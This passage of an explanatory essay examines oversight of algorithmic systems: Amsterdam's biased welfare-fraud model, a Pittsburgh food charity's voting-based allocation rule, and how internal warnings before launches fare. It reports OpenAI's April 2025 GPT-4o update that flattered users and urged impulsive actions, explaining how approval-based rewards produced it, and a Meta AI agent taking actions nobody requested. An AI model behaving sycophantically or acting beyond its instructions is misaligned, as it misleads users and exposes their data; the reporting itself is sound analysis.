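The middle row is the closest to what caseworkers did, with about 70 applications in 1,000 (7%) flagged. Its error rate is one in 20, yet more than two thirds of the people flagged would be honest. Even if the 70 included all 30 fraudulent applications, the other 40 would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

This supports the council's view that the search for fraud burdens many honest people, but it is a weaker argument against the software, because caseworkers face the same 3%. If they flag 70 people and the software could find as much fraud by flagging 50, honest applicants would be better off with the software. Smart Check was also looking for incorrect applications in general, and honest mistakes are presumably more common than fraud. The argument would count against Smart Check if the software flagged more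 people than the caseworkers did, which the city could find out only by testing it.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

A *false positive* here is an application that the model flags even though it did not need investigating. The city wanted the burden of these mistakes to fall equally on different groups, so it compared each group's *false positive share*, the fraction of all its members whom the model wrongly flags. If the model wrongly flags 10 out of 100 men and 10 out of 100 women, it treats both groups fairly by this measure.

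Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model:

| What the measure compares | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged people, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

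By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes, so by that measure the model looks harsher on them.

The measures in the table conflict because the share of people who needed investigating differed between the two groups. The percentages imply that this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants in this data, far higher than among ordinary applicants. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot be fair by all of these measures at once, so someone has to choose which ones to prioritize.

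The city chose its measure because needless investigations harm people. It rejected the measure in the last row as too focused on the model's efficiency. That seems right, but the measure in the second row would have served the city's purpose better. An honest applicant wants to know how likely the software is to flag honest people like them. The city's measure also depends on how many honest people a group contains, so it can make a group with few honest people look well treated.

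### The first test

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the test showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

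The model did this without data on anyone's nationality or gender, because other inputs can be linked to those traits. So removing sensitive inputs, as the developers did in response to the council's criticism, could not by itself make the model fair.

The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, which few organisations do before they automate a process. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were.

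### How reweighting works

The developers knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more in training and others for less. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the rest.

An invented example shows why this can work. Take 100 past cases from each group and sort them by what the model can see:

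| What the model sees | Western: needed investigating / did not | Non-Western: needed investigating / did not | Risk score before | Risk score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large unexplained assets | 30 / 10 | 30 / 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Several addresses | 5 / 5 | 25 / 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 10 / 40 | 5 / 15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The risk score is the share of cases in a row that needed investigating. Before reweighting, 30 of the 50 people with several addresses needed investigating, so their score is 0.60. This is above Smart Check's threshold of 0.56, so the model flags everyone in the first two rows. It wrongly flags 15 Western applicants (10 + 5) and 25 non-Western ones (10 + 15), giving false positive shares of 15% and 25%.

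Each case that should count for more now counts as 1.2 cases, and each one that should count for less counts as 0.8. In the row for several addresses, the cases that needed investigating add up to 5 × 1.2 + 25 × 0.8 = 26, and the cases that did not need it add up to 5 × 0.8 + 15 × 1.2 = 22. The row's new score is 26 / 48 = 0.54, which is below the threshold. The model now flags only people with large unexplained assets, and the false positive share is 10% in both groups.

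But the model no longer flags the 30 people with several addresses who did need investigating. The equality also depends on future applicants resembling past ones. If 14 rather than 10 in every 100 new Western applicants had large assets for innocent reasons, the model would be biased against Western applicants.

In Amsterdam, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The developers did not try to correct other biases, and the one against men remained. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. Lighthouse Reports also found that the share of flags that were mistaken now varied more between nationality groups.

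Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal averages can hide unfairness to smaller groups. If the model wrongly flags ten out of 100 migrants and ten out of 100 other people, the shares are equal even if nine of the ten wrongly flagged migrants are women. Also testing for bias against migrant women would help, but he pointed out that the same problem could recur among migrant women in certain postcodes. Bias is also harder to detect in smaller groups.

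De Koning took the corrected results as a sign that the project could continue. In internal tests the new model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to August according to the city. This time, applicants the software flagged could face an investigation.

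Smart Check led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. Investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers had chosen the cases. The bias had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not tested for.

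The first failure may have been easy to fix, since a higher threshold would have flagged fewer people. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which is to be expected when more than half of the cases used to train a model needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain why the bias had reversed.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a kinder account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on this point because it published its measures and the data behind them. However, it depended on the city to run the calculations, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The two accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination.

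With so few applications, it would have been hard to rule out chance as the cause of the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80 people. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would be 98 women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap of at least 18 people would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The gap in the pilot might therefore have been a real bias or just noise, and de Koning and others wanted about another 12 months of testing.

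In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot of Amsterdam's welfare algorithm, and in April 2024 the city council agreed to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the pilot stopped the project when the council could not

The Participation Council's criticism led the developers to change the inputs, and the bias test led them to change the model. Only the pilot led the city to abandon the project, although the council had recommended doing so 20 months earlier.

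The pilot probably had more influence because it tested for unintended discrimination, which the city had already agreed the project must prevent. After the pilot, Groot Wassink could not say that Smart Check met this condition. He also had a political reason to stop. He later told the city council that other parties "would have rightly criticized me" if he had defended an algorithm that showed enormous bias. In early November, De Zwart had also formally advised the city to end the project.

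The council had asked whether the city should use such software on welfare applicants at all. Developers cannot answer that by testing for bias, and nobody with the authority to stop the project had decided how much intrusion would be too much. So the developers removed inputs, which was the part of the advice they could turn into a technical task, and went ahead despite the rest.

In terms of the five steps, the council stated the risk clearly and early, and its warning reached the city, but the city did not consider the risk serious enough to stop. It is uncertain whether ending the project reduced harm. It prevented a wider launch, but the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said of the decision to stop, "It's a bit like no decision." The city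 promised a report on the caseworkers' bias, then postponed it several times.

Van der Vliet was not surprised by the pilot's results, and said that the Participation Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. By the time the city council confirmed the end of Smart Check, the Participation Council no longer existed. The municipality recorded its abolition that January, after an evaluation concluded that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The official notice does not mention Smart Check. The city planned a new arrangement and would consult organisations that represent benefit recipients in the meantime.

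### A food charity that let people vote on the rule

In Pittsburgh, a charity called 412 Food Rescue gave the people involved in its work more control over an algorithm. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to shelters, food pantries and other organisations. The charity's dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and often picked whichever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

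Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the charity for a year on software that would recommend recipients (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. None had a background in programming.

Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients. One might be ten minutes away in a well-off area, and the other 40 minutes away in a poor one. The researchers used these choices to train a small model to predict what that person would choose. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed all the sessions, ten decided that the trained model represented them better, and five preferred their own rule.

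When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda count, a voting method. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose a staff member's model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a youth club third, while a recipient's model ranks the pantry first, the club second and the shelter third. The pantry wins with three points, ahead of the shelter with two and the club with one.

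But the votes had different weights. Nearly all the participants thought the staff should have the most influence because they knew the whole operation. On average, participants gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. As a result, each staff member's vote counted about five times as much as that of someone from a recipient organisation. If the staff member's points in the example count five times, the shelter wins with ten points to the pantry's seven.

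The researchers ran the finished rule on 1,760 past donations and compared it with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 means equal shares, 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
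| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer journeys. The charity also learned from the process. Several volunteers' models gave as much weight to the recipients' needs as to short drives, which staff had assumed volunteers cared about most. Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger organisations.

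The comparison with dispatchers does not show how much the participation contributed. Dispatchers were busy and tended to pick organisations they remembered, so almost any systematic rule might have spread the food better. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, of 32. The researchers did not compare the participants' rule with one written by the staff alone. The results also come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face.

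Participants mostly considered the process fair and trusted the charity more afterwards. One volunteer trusted it less because she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. The participants had volunteered for the study, and all but one of them were white.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues explained that they generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Amsterdam did better in this respect, because benefit recipients sat on its council.

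The charity's technology platform later introduced a tool that suggests recipients to dispatchers. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces the tool back to the research with Lee's team. The tool excludes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, and favours those that are nearby or have not received a donation recently. Participants also considered these factors, but the description mentions no votes by volunteers, donors or recipients. It says the tool leaves out local data on food insecurity because the data has gaps in some areas. The tool seems to reflect some of what participants wanted, but they apparently did not keep control over the rule.

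### Participation or consultation?

The practical argument for participatory design is that the people affected know things developers don't. The volunteers' views on driving are one example. In the non-profit projects that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues described in 2026, experts who knew the users read daily logs, and their reports led developers to fix faults they might otherwise have missed. Another argument concerns legitimacy. A city can require people to submit to an investigation, so they should have some say in how it chooses whom to investigate.

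The main criticism is that organisations often ask for people's views without giving them any power. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, described participation as a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Amsterdam's Participation Council fits her fifth rung, placation, where citizens may advise but those in power keep the right to decide.

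This arrangement seems common. In *Co-Producing AI* (2025), Mushkani, Berard and colleagues reviewed 76 sources and concluded that most participation in AI projects is brief or limited to a single phase. Experts usually keep control over what problem the system should solve, how the organisation will use it and what happens afterwards. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a field without shared principles, so "participation" can refer to both three meetings in Amsterdam and a year of building models in Pittsburgh.

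Being able to define the problem would have mattered most in Amsterdam, but the city had been working on Smart Check for about two years when the Participation Council first saw it. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and the distrust that recipients felt. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such an algorithm could use similar data, and a false positive would mean only an unnecessary offer of help, as with Hello Baby in Allegheny County.

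The Pittsburgh participants did not have this power either. The charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, and the participants decided how it should weigh distance against need. That worked because everyone broadly agreed on the goal of getting food to people who needed it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well voting would work where opinions are polarised. If Amsterdam had used their method, council members could have voted on how much an applicant's assets should count, but not on whether to score applicants.

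Mushkani and colleagues would go further and give communities a veto. The idea came from four workshops they held in Montréal in 2024, where participants argued that the people who live with the consequences should make the decisions. One added that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. But the 20 participants were researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, so the workshops are weak evidence of what affected communities want. The workshops also could not show whether a veto leads to better systems.

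There are serious objections to a veto. Fifteen unelected people would have decided for about 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might have preferred software to a suspicious caseworker. Other residents pay for the benefits and have a legitimate interest in how the city checks applications. A veto can also keep a bad system in place. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged fewer people than the caseworkers did, stopping it in 2022 would have left more honest applicants under investigation.

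An organisation that invites people to participate should be prepared for them to say no. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on research into benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected the idea. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development so that people do not lose trust in government. But if many recipients reject such systems altogether, involving them will often lead to the same refusal as in Amsterdam, and ignoring that refusal could damage trust more than never having asked.

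Elected representatives are better placed than officials or an advisory council to settle a disagreement like this, since they answer to benefit recipients and to everyone else. Amsterdam's city council members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide. Officials could have given them the Participation Council's letter to consider a year earlier, before the software had flagged anyone for investigation.

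## Warnings raised inside companies before a launch

Amsterdam's Participation Council could criticise Smart Check but not stop it. Employees of technology companies are often in the same position. An engineer or tester may notice a problem before the public does, but a manager or client decides whether to act on it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and withdrew the update within days. Their warning was vague, which made it easy to set aside. But interviews with software engineers show that precise warnings can also fail if the people who give them cannot make anyone act.

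### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. The update of 25 April made the model *sycophantic*, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Someone who wanted to resign after one bad meeting, for example, might have received only encouragement.

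The testers warned OpenAI after it had trained the model, when the only decision left was whether to release it. The problem came from earlier choices about training. When OpenAI made those choices, it could also have asked what might go wrong.

### How rewarding approval can produce flattery

In the last part of training, the model writes answers and several *reward signals* score them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

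The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

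| | Main signal | User approval | Score if approval counts for 20% | Score if it counts for 35% | Score if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Suppose approval counts for 20% at first, and two teams each propose a change that adds 15 percentage points. Each team tests its change alone, finds that training still favours honesty at 35%, and reports no problem. With both changes, approval counts for 50% and training favours flattery.

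An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan and regret it a year later, after losing their savings.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI used several kinds of checks before releasing a model:

| Check | What happened with the April update |
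|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality | The results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | They mostly concerned malicious users, and none measured sycophancy |
| Conversations between the model and expert testers, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) | The users seemed to like the new model |

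None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. That research had not yet led to a test that a model had to pass before release.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

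The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had also used to train the model. A model trained to get approval will score well on that measure whether or not its answers are good for people.

A small trial is also likely to miss rare but serious harm. If the new model led one user in 100,000 to make a dangerous decision, a trial with 50,000 people would probably include no such case. But if all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time used the model, about 5,000 would make such a decision.

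OpenAI described a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have taken a few days to investigate what the testers had noticed. For example, it could have written 200 messages in which a user is clearly wrong and counted how often each version of the model agreed. If the old version agreed 30 times and the new one 60 times, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. OpenAI could then have weighed this result against the A/B test.

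### How OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its rules

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

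The model was easier to withdraw than most products because OpenAI still had the old version and ran both on its own computers. OpenAI could therefore reverse its decision in the way Collingridge recommended, but it could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch.
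- They can do so on the strength of testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The second rule addresses what went wrong in April, but it does not specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly. OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, and it included test results in the system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with that model in August 2025. The published score does not show whether a bad one would have stopped the launch, and it is even harder for outsiders to tell whether the company now gives testers' doubts more weight.

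OpenAI wrote both accounts of the April update and had an interest in presenting the mistake as an honest one. Still, it was unusually frank in mentioning the testers, whom it could have left out. It did not say in either account how many testers had doubts or whether anyone asked for a delay.

In terms of the five steps, people at OpenAI had noticed the general risk, but nobody clearly identified it in this update. The testers' doubts reached people who could have stopped the launch, but they did not rate the doubts as serious enough to do so. OpenAI changed the design only after the public had used the update.

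### What software engineers object to

Many engineers know exactly what worries them, unlike OpenAI's testers, who had a feeling they could not pin down. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The engineers had been programming for an average of 17 years, and most lived in North America or Europe. The survey was not limited to AI, though most of the interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind.

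The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three people mentioned job losses, which the IBM developers also rarely mentioned.

Widder and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how much of the organisation's business a concern called into question. Some engineers objected to a fault that everyone would want to fix, and others to a feature, a whole product or the company's reason for existing. These are five of the cases:

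| Concern | What the engineer did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A possible error in software that simulated construction cranes | Reported it | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| An app that tracked workers through their personal phones | Proposed switching off the tracking outside the work site | The manager shared the concern but refused because it was too much work |
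| Rounded map coordinates that would wrongly deny people insurance | Proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary | The client refused, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire him |
| Software that identifies people by their faces | Argued for an easier project with fewer dangerous uses | The project changed |
| A company that made payday loans | Considered it pointless to object | The business continued |

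The engineer in the insurance case gave a very precise warning. He knew which calculation was wrong, who would suffer and how to prevent it. He had also lost belongings in a flood himself. He resigned after the client told him that she didn't care and that he just needed to do the work.

Widder and colleagues' survey asked how each concern was resolved, but they published no overall success rate. Such a rate would mean little anyway, because people with frustrating experiences may have been more likely to respond. A 2024 survey of 421 developers gives a better idea of how common regret is. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

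### Warnings that changed a product

In the face recognition case, a warning changed an AI system while it was still being planned. A researcher was working on *identification*, which finds out who is in a picture. He worried about its use at borders and in police stations, and could not think of a use free of ethical problems. He persuaded his managers to switch to *verification*, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. Verification can unlock a phone for its owner, but the police cannot use it alone to identify people in a crowd.

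He raised concerns about bias and surveillance, but also pointed out that the team was understaffed and that verification was easier to build. It is impossible to say which argument persuaded the managers. Widder and colleagues found that engineers often presented ethical concerns as business concerns in this way. The tactic only works when the safer design is also cheaper or more profitable.

Another engineer thought that a rushed update to hospital software would put patients at risk. He refused to do the work and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

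Resigning sometimes stops a project too. The engineer who objected to tracking workers' phones later heard that the client cancelled the project after he left. But another respondent reported that after he turned down a contract, the company hired someone else. He wished he had taken the contract and done the work badly.

These accounts all come from the engineers themselves, who may overestimate their influence on the decisions. The accounts also end with the decisions, so they do not show whether the decisions prevented harm. For example, another company may have sold the police a facial recognition system instead.

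### Who can afford to object

The engineers' personal circumstances affected what they were willing to risk. Some mentioned having savings, no debt, or parents who would take them in. One no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Others had families to support. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they cannot quickly find another job.

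Some also feared for their careers. A director told one interviewee in humanitarian aid that the sector was small and his career there was "pretty much over".

Some respondents found it easier to speak up where they had trust and access to executives, but others found it harder to disappoint a friendly boss. The researcher who changed the face recognition project said that working remotely had helped, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

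Engineers have more power when they act together, because a company can replace one person more easily than a whole team. But only two participants mentioned unions, and the one who had tried to organise colleagues had done so alone.

Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training and checklists focus too much on spotting problems and too little on the power to fix them. They recruited people who already had a concern, which favours this conclusion. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), a study based on interviews with 40 developers, found instead that developers had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. The decision to add a thumbs-up signal to a model's training, for instance, could easily look purely technical to the person making it.

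### When a value has no number

People whose job includes responsible AI can also struggle to get their concerns heard. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at ten organisations, including engineers, designers, managers and policy advisers. A recruitment agency had looked for people who actively worked on values such as fairness and privacy, so the interviewees probably paid more attention to these values than most practitioners do.

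Eighteen of the 23 practitioners were comfortable discussing privacy and security, for which their companies often had compliance departments and established procedures. Teams tended to postpone less familiar values. Three practitioners said they gave lower priority to values that had no accepted measure, such as avoiding harm in general. Two others had suggested ways to make a model's decisions more interpretable, but their colleagues pushed for accuracy because it was easier and needed less computing power.

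One team was building a model to automate street lighting for a client. The team wanted to prioritize areas with high crime rates so that their streets would not go dark. The client objected that people there would damage the lights again and create a backlog of repairs. The team's request ended up in a backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it.

The client could count unfinished repairs, but the team apparently had no comparable figure for how many people might be attacked on a dark street. Such a figure might not have changed the decision, because the client paid for the model and would not suffer the consequences of the attacks.

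In some teams, one or two volunteers did all the work of raising concerns, often on top of their normal jobs and without recognition. A couple of practitioners stopped doing it. In other companies, senior managers had chosen the values in advance, and one engineer said the conversations about them happened "above my pay grade". This made it easier to get support for the chosen values and harder to add a new one.

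Objections were especially unwelcome late in a project. One engineer said that fixing a fairness problem usually meant changing the model "from the ground-up", because the fault was in the data. Another saw a benefit in late objections because they let the team improve a product before it hurt anyone.

The practitioners had found ways to raise disagreements. One researcher asked colleagues to argue from each other's positions at the start of a project, then had the team agree on a short list of priorities. Another practitioner joined half-hour sessions where teams could discuss a conflict with an expert, and gave them concrete examples. For instance, a seemingly harmless explanation of why a user sees certain content could be very painful for someone shown baby products after a miscarriage. Varanasi and Goyal report that such tactics helped teams talk, but they did not measure whether the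 products became safer.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

A company can give a warning more force by requiring someone outside the product team to approve each launch. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used to require this. Its reviewers considered whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information, and they had to approve the feature before it could reach billions of users.

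Allyn and Bond (May 2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that, according to internal documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

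Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

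Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more positive. She argued that people can only review so much and that automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people check the system.

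In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 employees who worked on risk, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cited the New York Times. Meta said that AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing the results later, and that people would still review "high or novel risk" products.

By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass of most risk reviews at Meta, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that the system scans proposals and code for problems before testing begins and that experts check its work. He wrote that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default".

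Reviewing a product while engineers are still writing the code is an advantage. An AI system can also check every proposal against hundreds of data protection laws, which would exhaust a human reviewer. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but doesn't give figures for how many risks the old and new processes missed.

Even a low error rate could matter at Meta's scale. Protti puts the number of reviews at tens of thousands a year. Suppose there are 30,000, the system decides 27,000 without human review, and it wrongly treats 1% of those as low-risk. That would lead to 270 risky launches a year. An audit of one decision in 20 would find about 14 of them, some perhaps after launch. Human reviewers would also have missed some of the 270, and only Meta has the data to compare their error rate with the system's.

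The larger change is that reviewers may no longer get the chance to hold back a feature they would consider dangerous. Under the process described in the 2025 documents, they may never see it unless the software or the product team refers it to them, and Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

Meta's employees have continued to raise concerns. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* reported on internal posts about Muse, an AI agent that had taken actions nobody requested. Employees worried that it might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Human reviewers might also have missed such a fault, so this is not evidence that automated review caused it.

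The company also paused a project that collected detailed data about employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems, but only after some of the data had become visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

### Too vague, or too little power?

Warnings may fail because they are too vague to compete with measured benefits. This explanation fits the GPT-4o update well. Managers had to weigh figures showing that users liked the model against testers' feeling that something was off. If they had delayed every update that made a tester uneasy, they would have held back some good ones.

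*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Meta employees warned that AI moderators miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. Both could be right, because a system can improve on average while getting worse in one language, such as Turkish. Meta's figure sounds more solid than the employees' warning but doesn't address it.

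However, vagueness cannot explain the insurance case, where the engineer described the error and proposed a fix. It also cannot explain why the manager who agreed about tracking workers still refused to pay for the fix. Developers at IBM similarly postponed controls because of the engineering effort.

The other explanation is that the people who give warnings lack power. This fits both of those cases and the hospital case, where an engineer got a response by refusing to work. It fits GPT-4o less well, because the testers' doubts reached the people in charge, and testers who only felt that something was "slightly" off might not have used a veto even if they'd had one.

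Power seems to matter most when the organisation would not itself suffer from the harm. The crane company was already nervous after several well-known accidents, so an ordinary report was enough. The insurance client had nothing obvious to lose by turning away homeowners who should have qualified, and the engineer could not make her care. This pattern comes from only a handful of stories, but it fits what the IBM developers said about ranking risks by their effect on the business.

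The two explanations also overlap, because people with power decide what to measure. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance but no release test for it, so its testers had only their impressions. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that common practices in AI ethics give numbers more authority than lived experience. If a company considers only warnings backed by numbers, the people who decide which tests to fund also decide which warnings it can consider.

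A company could deal with both problems by letting any tester or engineer delay a launch by a few days, but not veto it. During the delay, someone outside the product team would try to turn the concern into a test, and a named manager would have to respond to the result in writing. This would have suited GPT-4o, whose testers needed time to work out what was wrong. It would do less for the insurance engineer, whose client already understood the problem. The engineer needed someone with the power to refuse the work, such as an outside regulator or an employer willing to lose the contract.

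## Reviews that can stop or change a project

Some reviewers, unlike the insurance engineer in the previous section, can hold up a project because it cannot get funding or launch until they finish. At Stanford University, a panel of academics examines AI research proposals before the funder releases a grant. Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire before they launch software that helps make decisions about people. The European Union's AI Act also requires assessments, but it mostly leaves developers to do their own.

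There is some evidence that Stanford's review changes designs, since 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said it had influenced theirs. Canada's assessment comes with firmer requirements, but departments score their own systems, and a difference of a few points can mean that important safeguards are no longer required.

### How Stanford makes a grant wait

American universities have ethics committees, called institutional review boards, which protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board would therefore ask whether volunteers had agreed to test a stress sensor, but not whether employers might later use it to watch their staff.

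Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover these wider risks. The academics who founded it, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers add a statement of at least one page to their grant application. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state principles that their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
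2. The funder judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The researchers see the comments but not the ratings.
4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals. It clears some and asks the researchers behind others to respond.
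5. The panel's chairs discuss the risks and controls with those researchers until the panel is satisfied. As a last resort, it can recommend against funding.
6. The funder makes the final decision and releases the money.

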